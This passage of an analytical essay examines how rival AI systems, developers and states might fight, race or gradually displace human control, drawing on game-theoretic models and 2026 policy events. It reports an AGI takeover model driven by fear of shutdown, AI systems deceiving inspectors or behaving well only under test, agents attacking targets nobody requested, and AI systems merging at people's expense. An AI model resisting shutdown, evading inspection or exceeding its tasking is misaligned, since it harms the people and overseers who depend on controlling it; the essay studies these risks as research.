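Powell adds that keeping the peace can leave both sides worse off than fighting. Suppose two equally strong systems split the prize of 100 evenly, but each has to spend 25 on defences to keep the other from attacking. Peace is then worth 25 to each. A war would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, if the winner no longer needed defences. Both would gain by agreeing to disarm, but each would have to trust the other to do it.

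### Clashing demands and wars that cost the systems little

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends Fearon's list to AI systems. That list includes hidden information and the inability to make binding promises. Clifton adds miscoordination, a failure to coordinate on one of several peaceful outcomes, which can happen when each side commits to a demand before it knows what the other has committed to. In this case the two sides want different things, unlike the ambulance drivers in Hammond and colleagues' example.

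Clifton argues informally that these causes cover every case in which rational agents end up with an outcome they all dislike, apart from a few implausible ones. In one of these exceptions, a system refuses to cooperate because it suspects that the other side punishes cooperators.

War might also do little harm to the systems but terrible harm to people. Two AI systems might count damage to their computers as a cost but give no weight to human deaths. If war cost each of them 1 instead of 10, the bargaining range in the first example would shrink from 50–70 to 59–61. A deal would then be possible only if their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to no more than 102%, so a slight disagreement could rule one out. Fearon noted a similar problem among people, since leaders who start wars often leave soldiers and citizens to suffer the harm.

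Some goals would make fighting even more attractive. A spiteful system values its rival's losses, which partly make up for its own. An unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept less than it wanted. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an AI system would lose nothing from conflict, but milder versions of these preferences would still make deals harder to reach.

Training could produce spiteful preferences by accident. If developers keep whichever agents score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can do well either by improving its own play or by hurting its opponents. A system that learns from human behaviour might also copy grudges that people would disown on reflection. Developers could look for training set-ups that reward spite and change them.

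### Reading each other's code

AI systems might be able to solve trust problems that people can't. Software can be copied and inspected, so one system could let another examine it to make sure of how it would behave.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on a result that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004 about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. For example, both players might get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they betray each other, but if only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, rational players betray each other and get 1 each.

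In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. If both submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and betrays any other, they get 3 each. A player who submitted anything else would be betrayed and get at most 1, so neither gains by changing programs alone. Economists call such a situation an equilibrium, and this kind is a program equilibrium.

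The identical-copy rule is fragile. Two programs that behave identically but differ by a single blank space will betray each other. A more flexible program simulates the other one and copies its choice. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so a small fraction of the time, each cooperates without running the simulation. If that fraction is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average.

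DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this approach to secrets. In their example, a country is on the verge of war with a rival over territory. Its army is strong, but the rival thinks it is probably weak and offers it a poor deal. The country could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover vulnerabilities in its defences that the rival could exploit in a surprise attack. So the country refuses inspections, and the two fight.

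This example is an exception to a well-known argument that parties should reveal their secrets voluntarily, because proving strength here also reveals information that an enemy could use. The argument is that strong parties will prove their strength if they can, so everyone will assume that those who stay silent are weak. The moderately strong then have a reason to prove their strength too, until only the weakest are silent.

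DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that a system reveal its secrets only to a rival whose program has committed to the agreed deal. They prove that an efficient outcome, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, is then possible in equilibrium. They describe this as an upper bound on how well advanced systems could cooperate, and say that current systems lack the necessary abilities. The theorem also allows many bad equilibria, so it doesn't show that rivals would find a good one.

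Two other papers show why disclosure without commitment can fail. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a problem in markets for information, where a buyer wants to see the information before paying but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. Parties to any negotiation run a similar risk if they can't promise not to exploit what they learn. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games between an attacker and a defender in which adding a well-informed AI leaves the defender worse off. The harm would disappear if the AI could commit in advance to staying silent. Without that commitment, nobody expects it to stay silent, because it will have a reason to speak once it knows the facts.

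### Whether the code on display is the code in use

All these results assume that each party sees the other's real program. In practice, a system could show its rival a peaceful program and run a different one. It might also show its real program while keeping another copy elsewhere with different instructions. Even an accurate copy could behave well under inspection if it detected the test.

A digital signature can prove that a file hasn't changed since somebody signed it, but not that that file is the one controlling the missiles. Stronger proof would require access to the machines and a way to account for every machine that could run a hidden copy. A trusted third party could host both systems and check what they run. But if that party can also punish cheating, it starts to resemble the higher authority whose absence caused the problem.

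Real programs would also be much harder to read than the few lines in Tennenholtz's example. A modern AI model is mostly billions of numbers, and an inspector who had all of them still wouldn't know what the model would do in a crisis. Clifton suggests that running expensive simulations of a very complex system may be the only way to learn how willing it is to fight. More capable systems would be better at inspecting others but also at deceiving inspectors, and nobody knows which ability would grow faster.

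Clifton points out that AI systems might become able to start destructive wars well before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. During that period they might be no better than people at making deals. A system might also avoid spending months making itself more transparent if a rival would use that time to get ahead.

### Merging goals and racing to commit

In what Clifton calls a value handshake, two rival systems could merge by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement. If one system would have had a 60% chance of winning a war, for instance, the successor might give that system's goals 60% of the weight. Neither rival would need to trust the other after the handover, because neither would still control anything.

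The handover is the difficult part, because both systems have to give their weapons and computers to the successor, and either could gain a decisive advantage by holding something back. They would also have to check the successor for hidden loyalties. If the systems are aligned with the two states or companies they serve, those states or companies would also have to agree to give up control, which seems very unlikely. If the systems aren't aligned, they might merge at people's expense.

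The ability to make binding commitments can also cause wars. In the first example, A will accept anything from 50 upwards and B will concede up to 70. Suppose they would normally settle on 60 for A. If A binds itself to accept no less than 68, B does better to give in than to fight, and the same is true for A if B binds itself to concede no more than 52. If both commit at the same time, they fight, even though each would have accepted the other's demand if it had not committed itself.

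Each side may still find the gamble worth taking. If B hasn't committed, A gets 68 by committing and 60 by waiting. If B has committed, A gets 52 by waiting and 50 by committing, because committing then means war. So committing is the better bet for A if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that B hasn't committed yet. B faces the same calculation. A side that first checks whether the other has committed may find that it has to give in, so both have a reason to commit early, without checking. Researchers call this a commitment race.

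Better inspection doesn't remove this problem, because a system may have to commit before it can find out what the other has done. Clifton discusses some partial remedies. Commitments could include a clause that sends both sides to a new round of bargaining if their demands clash. Developers could also give a system a surrogate goal, so that it responds to threats to do something harmless as it would to threats against what its principal values. If the surrogate goal were that nobody simulates clouds, a rival could threaten to simulate them, and little would be lost if it carried out the threat.

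More reliable commitments make treaties easier to keep, but they also make threats more believable, so systems may make more threats. Clifton is unsure whether a modest improvement in AI systems' ability to commit would reduce or increase the total damage from conflict.

### Whether one aggressive system is enough

Some researchers worry that a single AI unwilling to make a deal could start a wider war. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, conjectures that if even one of several AGIs would lose nothing by trying to seize power, every equilibrium involves some conflict.

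The paper's formal model has only one AGI and one human authority. The AGI earns a reward of 1 at each step and multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ for each step it has to wait. Under human control, it is shut down with probability p at each step, so staying is worth 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)). Taking over is worth γ / (1 − γ) − C, where C is what the AGI loses in the takeover. With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, staying is worth about 50 and taking over is worth 99 − C. The AGI therefore takes over unless it would lose about 49 steps' worth of reward by doing so, and people who understand this will try to shut it down first.

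Saklakov's argument compares a takeover with the status quo, but Fearon's central point is to compare war with the best available deal. If the AGI could trust people's promise never to shut it down, not taking over would be worth 100 to it, more than even a takeover without losses. The difficulty is making the promise believable, which is a standard commitment problem. Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. An AGI that might fail would try only if its chances were good enough, and other powerful systems could keep those chances too low.

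The conjecture for several AGIs is unproven and seems too strong. One aggressive system is enough to cause a war only when the others can neither deter nor appease it. Extra parties can still make peace harder to keep, since every pair needs a deal that holds. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), having more than two players made war between language models 16.3 percentage points more likely.

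### Systems trained in isolation

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of training AI prepares it badly for a world with other powerful agents. Developers train models on fixed collections of text and score them on fixed tests. Unlike tests, competitors, customers and governments change their strategies as a model gets better at dealing with them. If a system exploits a pattern in their behaviour, they have a reason to change it, and the more aggressively the system exploits the pattern, the sooner it disappears.

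Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. This can include competition and is much broader than avoiding war. Their argument is most relevant to clashing commitments, where several peaceful deals exist and the parties have to converge on one. A system that had only faced fixed opponents might be poor at judging what a rival will insist on.

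One objection is that a very capable system could predict how others will react. The reply is that its arrival would create situations with no precedent in its training data, other agents would change their behaviour in response to its predictions, and there would be too many possible combinations of behaviour to model. These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but people often reach deals despite imperfect predictions. A capable system could also keep learning about its rivals after its release.

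The paper reports no experiment that tests its main claim, and part of its conclusion is built into its definitions. Its extreme case is a "solipsistic" superintelligence that can predict everything except how the world will respond to its own deployment. Such a system would obviously struggle to cooperate, but ordinary training would not necessarily produce one. The paper's proposed remedy, training and testing systems among opponents that adapt, would be useful in any case.

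### Flash war

A war could also begin without any disagreement over a deal. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) includes a story about two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons. Each sets its system to respond to an attack by annihilating the enemy and the enemy's allies, intending only to deter an attack. Then one system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, and the resulting war kills everyone.

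In this "flash war", both countries would have preferred peace at every moment, and neither overestimates its strength or breaks a promise. The danger comes from their commitment to retaliate automatically. This deters an enemy because nobody can call it off, but it also means that nobody can stop it after a false alarm. AI systems that were very good at binding themselves could therefore keep treaties more reliably, but also build more dangerous deterrents.

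Putting people in charge of the final decision may not help. In a second version of Critch's story, human officers watch the system's output and have public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. The system malfunctions, the officers follow their orders, and the result is the same as in the first version. Officers add protection only if they have time to check the warning and are allowed to question it.

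The risk of accidental war also grows with the number of rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that each rival's warning system produces a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, that these failures are independent, and that every false alarm starts a war. The chance of war over 50 years is then about 10% with two such systems and about 39% with ten. A single dominant power would not need a warning system of this kind.

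More accurate sensors would lower the risk, but Critch argues that the practice of answering threats with threats is as much a cause as the malfunction. Countries could also lower the risk by keeping weapons that can survive a first strike, which would give them time to confirm an attack with a second source before responding. If AI made those weapons easier to find and destroy, waiting would become more dangerous, and governments would have a stronger reason to let machines decide.

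## Does a race between developers or states make the danger greater?

The conflicts described so far require at least two powerful AI systems. A race to build such systems can do harm earlier, because a developer that fears losing may release a system before anyone knows how to control it.

A race can end with a single system, so its danger is an argument against having several developers, and only indirectly against having several finished systems. A race is more dangerous when the competitors expect a single winner. A company that expects to share the market loses little by finishing three months late, but a state that expects the winner to dominate the world indefinitely has a reason to skip almost any safety precaution.

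### Racing to the precipice

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on a model from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team equally.

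A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), since the leader succeeds with probability s. The follower is indifferent between the two when

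s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

This is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still stay in front. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety without falling behind.

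When µ is 1, small gaps between two teams are more common than large ones, and the average chance of disaster is e − e²/3, where e is the enmity between the teams. That is 67% at an enmity of 1 and 42% at 0.5. The race also lowers the teams' own expected payoffs. At an enmity of 1, each team can expect 0.17, which is half of the 33% chance that the project succeeds, compared with 0.5 if both took every precaution.

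The same formulas give the effect of adding teams and of changing what they know. With µ still at 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

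More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely in every row of the table. But more teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are always the safest. Teams that know they are closely matched have the strongest reason to skimp on safety. The risk also falls as µ rises, because skimping on safety then helps a team less. With full information, doubling µ has exactly the same effect as halving enmity.

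These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions always slow development, that there is one winner, and that each team chooses its safety level once, whereas real developers can watch each other for years and change course.

### What later models change

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds. Developers who skip precautions save money and move faster, but each risks a setback that wipes out only its own gains. That setback is more like a scandal that ruins one company than a loss of control over AI, which would harm everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) keeps the 2013 model and adds a promise by developers to give away much of any enormous profit. If firms believe the promise, winning is worth less to them, so they have less reason to skip precautions to win.

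*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm's top speed of 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

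The result depends on the effective hazard, the model's single measure of how dangerous racing is. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms cannot keep to a safe pace, because either would earn more by racing whatever the other did. If it is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is stable and permanent racing by both firms no longer is. Between these two cutoffs, both outcomes are stable. For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

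In one example from the middle range, a leader whose rival never slows down would earn 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while. This small difference is enough to keep the leader racing. Both firms would be better off if they both kept to a safe pace, but neither can bring that about alone.

Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to maintain. If firms can see a rival's new model only when it goes on sale, a firm that breaks an agreement can build a lead before anyone reacts. In part of the middle range, firms keep to a safe pace only if that delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about secrecy, because in their model a team that learns how close its rivals are can only speed up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the team can also notice cheating and respond, which makes that model more relevant to any attempt to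 slow down by agreement.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster a race goes than a coordinated effort would. Its model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the rule that would be best for the companies as a group, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4%.

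The companies go too fast for two reasons. Each bears only part of the risk its speed creates, and each wants to win the commercial prize. If racing carries a 75% risk, removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. It closes 69% if racing carries a 25% risk.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. The large role of competition therefore follows partly from these inputs. The common rule is also drastic, because by the paper's formula, taking 69 months would mean cutting capability research from half of all computing power to less than 0.1%.

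The comparisons between policies are more useful than the absolute risk figures. If one company adopts the common rule alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so most of the benefit is lost. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, without otherwise changing the race, lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%. If every company published its discoveries immediately, all would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. Gan notes that real open releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

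### When a state would choose to pause

The usual argument for racing treats states as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the equivalent of betrayal. *Against racing to AGI* rejects this model, partly because a state that races makes its rivals more likely to race too.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause until it is safe. A stripped-down version shows the logic. Two equally capable states value winning at 1 and losing at 0. If only one races, it wins. If both do the same thing, each has a 50% chance. Let a catastrophe be five times as bad as winning is good. The first state's average payoffs are then:

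| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| Race | 0.10 | −0.33 |

A state does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. If it is unsure, pausing is better when it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above about 52%. That threshold falls to 14% if a catastrophe is 20 times as bad as winning is good. But if a catastrophe is less than about 2.3 times as bad, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

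In the full model of Roussel and colleagues, the states' relative strength also matters, and near-equal states are the most tempted to sprint. A clear leader may pause because its lead is large enough to allow it, while the state behind it sees a chance to catch up by taking risks. A pause is easier to sustain if losing is less disastrous. In the simplified version, giving the loser 0.3 instead of 0 lowers the threshold from 2.3 to 1.3.

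*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, in which rivals race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The right-hand column of the table helps to explain the disagreement. If the rival is certain to race, a catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad whether or not the state races, so its size doesn't affect the state's choice. The size matters only if the state's own restraint makes the rival's restraint more likely. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether states can influence each other, and only partly about how bad a catastrophe would be.

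Roussel and colleagues argue that growing fear of losing control of AI is making a pause more plausible. They cite open letters, statements by researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the model depends on what governments think when a rival is close behind, and this evidence covers only scientists and the public.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Attitudes to risk alone didn't explain the results. The pattern fits the prediction that the side in second place is harder to restrain, although governments may behave differently from volunteers in an abstract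 game.

### The security dilemma

In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state's attempt to make itself safer makes another feel less safe, and the second state's response alarms the first, even if neither wants a fight. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

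Defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart from offensive ones. A model that finds software flaws for the owner to fix can also find them for an attacker, and a data centre looks the same from the air whether it is used for defence or attack. Even a company's product can look like a state's weapon. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives the example of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any human, which Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated as a sign of American state power.

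The nuclear arms race is the standard comparison. In 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 warheads between them, and each had built them partly because the other did. They later agreed to deep cuts, which suggests that even bitter rivals can reverse a race.

Nuclear rivals had some advantages that AI rivals lack. Missile silos and bombers are large enough to count from space. A country whose warheads could survive an attack could still retaliate, so it could tolerate being behind. Owning a better bomb also made no money, so nuclear rivals lacked the commercial motive that AI developers have to improve their models even without an enemy.

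Accidents also differ, because a careless bomb project mostly endangered its own country, while an AI system that escapes control could harm everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind, and compares several powers doing so to "global Russian roulette". If three powers each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 27%. The paper adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and that it would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

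### Attacking before a rival wins

A declining state can have a reason to attack a rising one if it can't trust the rising state's promises. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this commitment problem to superintelligence. Other countries can usually punish a state that breaks a treaty, but they could not punish one that had gained a decisive strategic advantage, so they would have little reason to trust the promises it made beforehand.

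Delaney thinks that if only one country had superintelligence, it would be more than 50% likely to gain such an advantage. Hidden information adds to the danger. Satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which algorithms are running in it, and companies may keep their best models to themselves for longer.

One reader who had studied the question put the chance below 10%, arguing that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable another country's nuclear weapons reliably. Another expected foreign governments to see AI mainly as a commercial product, whose military uses would arrive as gradually as those of computers did. These objections depend partly on how governments perceive AI, which matters because a government that wrongly believes it is about to lose its independence has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

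*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could calm such fears. The United States would not have to remove them completely. A rival has reason to attack only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival put the chances of these at 50%, 50% and 30%, the combined chance would be 7.5%, and even modest reassurance might keep that figure below the level at which war seems worthwhile. The reassurance would also need to last only until the rival could catch up.

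The paper gives two reasons why a promise of restraint would be hard to believe. First, AI might make the United States so powerful that penalties that deter it today would no longer matter. Going back on a public promise would damage its reputation, but the gains from domination could be far larger, and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy. Second, intentions change, since a sincere government can lose an election or develop new ambitions as it gains power.

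For these reasons the paper also considers measures that would make domination difficult or impossible, even if a future government wanted it. Delaney suggests AI systems that would refuse to help their own country overpower others, and better lie detection to test whether leaders intend to keep the agreements they sign. Both depend on rivals being able to check that the safeguards are real.

### Deterrence by sabotage

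In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats instead. They argue that states will stop any rival from seeking sole control of superintelligence, sabotaging its projects if necessary. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction. The methods range from spying and covert tampering to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. If every government expects its own attempt to be thwarted, none has much reason to try.

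Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang borrow the name from mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other could retaliate. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack, and everyone can see when a city has been bombed. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government must judge from incomplete evidence how close the rival is. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The government may overlook real progress and act too late, or misread ordinary research and risk an unnecessary war.

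Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, criticise the nuclear analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) and warn that the strategy could itself cause instability. Developers who expect sabotage have reasons to bury their computers, spread them over many sites and hide their progress, which would make rivals more suspicious. Even a successful attack might cause only a short delay if the victim still had its researchers and copies of its software.

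The proposal seems more plausible for small acts of sabotage than for large ones. A covert cyberattack that spoils a training run may not provoke a war, but it may also do too little to deter anyone. Bombing a data centre would set a project back further, but a nuclear-armed state might treat it as an act of war.

### Critics of the arms-race comparison

All this assumes that rivals are in an arms race. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, disputes that in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). The term usually means that rivals increase military spending abnormally fast in response to each other, but AI was then a very small part of defence budgets. Scharre also points out that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, like electricity or the computer, rather than a weapon.

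General-purpose technologies have no obvious finish line. The countries that gained most from electricity were those that used it well, and building the first power station didn't give any country a decisive lead. If AI is similar, a lead of a few months in building AI systems matters less than decades of putting them to use, and there is no winner-takes-all prize of the kind assumed in models of the race.

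Scharre still considers military competition in AI dangerous because armed forces may rush systems into service without enough testing, fearing that others will do so first. Scharre argued in an earlier article, *Killer Apps* (2019), that this was a greater danger to each country than falling behind.

The argument about the finish line is weakest if AI comes to improve itself so fast that a small lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage. Electricity never made such rapid improvements to itself possible. Companies have also spent far more on AI since Scharre wrote, although mostly to sell services. But critics of the race need only show that a decisive lead is uncertain enough, and the dangers of haste large enough, to make racing a bad bet.

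In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the danger of describing AI development as a race from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning one. Leaders who keep hearing that a rival is racing may start to race even if the rival wasn't. Describing AI this way also makes it harder to discuss safety openly or build trust, because it makes caution look like defeat. They recommend describing AI as a shared project for the common good, and ask researchers to challenge the description of AI as a race.

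History gives some support to this worry. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was in fact ahead, but it still built hundreds more missiles.

The effect of rhetoric depends on which game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state races whatever it believes about its rival, so changing the language achieves little. In the example above, where a state will pause if it is at least 52% confident that its rival will, a few alarming speeches could lower both sides' confidence enough to start a race. Reassuring speeches could restore that confidence, provided each side had some way to check them.

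Competition can also raise safety standards. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Will Hunt, 2020) found little sign of a race to the bottom in aviation's adoption of AI, and some evidence of a slow race to the top. Airlines and aircraft makers compete fiercely, but passengers avoid airlines they think unsafe, a crash can cost a manufacturer billions, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it can carry passengers.

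The Boeing 737 MAX shows that these pressures can fail. Boeing rushed its development to compete with a new Airbus model, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, at enormous cost to the company. The industry could learn from those crashes because each killed a limited number of people and investigators could find the cause. A developer that lost control of a superintelligence might get no second attempt. AI companies also released most of their models without anything like aircraft certification, so aviation is better evidence for regulated competition than for competition alone.

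### Attempts to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, he argued, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

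The plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would help with this step because some of the coordination raises legal problems. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

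That step fits what Fudenberg and Koh found, since evaluators inside a company could reveal a secret sprint before the resulting model went on sale. But the step doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. If Gan is right, a company that also slowed down on its own would achieve much less than a rule that slowed everyone.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. The competitors' support matters because each can now slow down with less fear that the others reject the idea altogether. But expressing support requires little of them until somebody sets a limit.

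Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race down. Other critics warn that government limits could protect established companies from new competitors. A leader's self-interest doesn't make its proposal wrong, since a leader can usually pause more easily than a follower can, but it does make followers suspicious. The third step of Amodei's plan has the same problem, because he also wants to preserve America's lead, and China has little reason to accept a pace that keeps it in second place unless it fears a disaster more than staying behind.

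On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed this the next day. The two governments planned their next exchange for November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). A direct line could help stop a false alarm from becoming a war, but it doesn't remove either side's reason to race.

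On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement with four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start". The agreement has no penalties and does not limit the pace of AI development. In Gan's model such audits can reduce the risk by improving safety work, but the companies race as fast as before because each still gains as much from being first.

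In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed laws with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Under legal limits, unlike voluntary ones, a company could slow down knowing that its domestic rivals had to do the same. The essay rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. An American law could not bind a Chinese company, so Amodei also wants to keep restrictions on exports to China while the two governments negotiate.

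On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from his office, says that nations must urgently unite behind this principle. Burnham wants a deal in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems, according to the Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

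EconoTimes's *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reports that the proposed Manchester Compact would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for developers to report incidents and for independent safety checks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead the effort but needs the United States and China to join. Both countries belong to the G20 and have already agreed to talk about incidents, so the reporting rules may be the easiest part to negotiate. None of the three measures limits how fast anyone develops AI, but independent checks would make it easier to verify such a limit if governments later agreed on one.

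## Could competition take control from people without a war?

People could lose control of AI slowly, rather than suddenly through a war or a reckless race. Companies and governments might hand one task after another to AI to avoid losing to rivals that do, until people no longer decide anything important.

People can delegate decisions without losing control. They already let pilots and central banks decide for them, and they can still change the rules or replace the decision-makers. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence, which could happen even if they were still numerous and rich.

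### The production web

Besides the flash war story, the AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains the best-known story of this kind. It begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing firms use it to build management assistants, which study a company's cash flow and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly and even settle quarrels. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it.

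The most automated companies close deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. They include builders, utilities, suppliers of materials, and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web", an economy that needs nothing from outside companies. One of these companies develops software that can do engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced almost all the workers, who leave with generous payoffs.

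These companies switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow for them, and auditors lose track of what the companies are doing. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes it hard to take the companies to court, because competition cases mostly depend on whether consumers are worse off. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just keeping it content.

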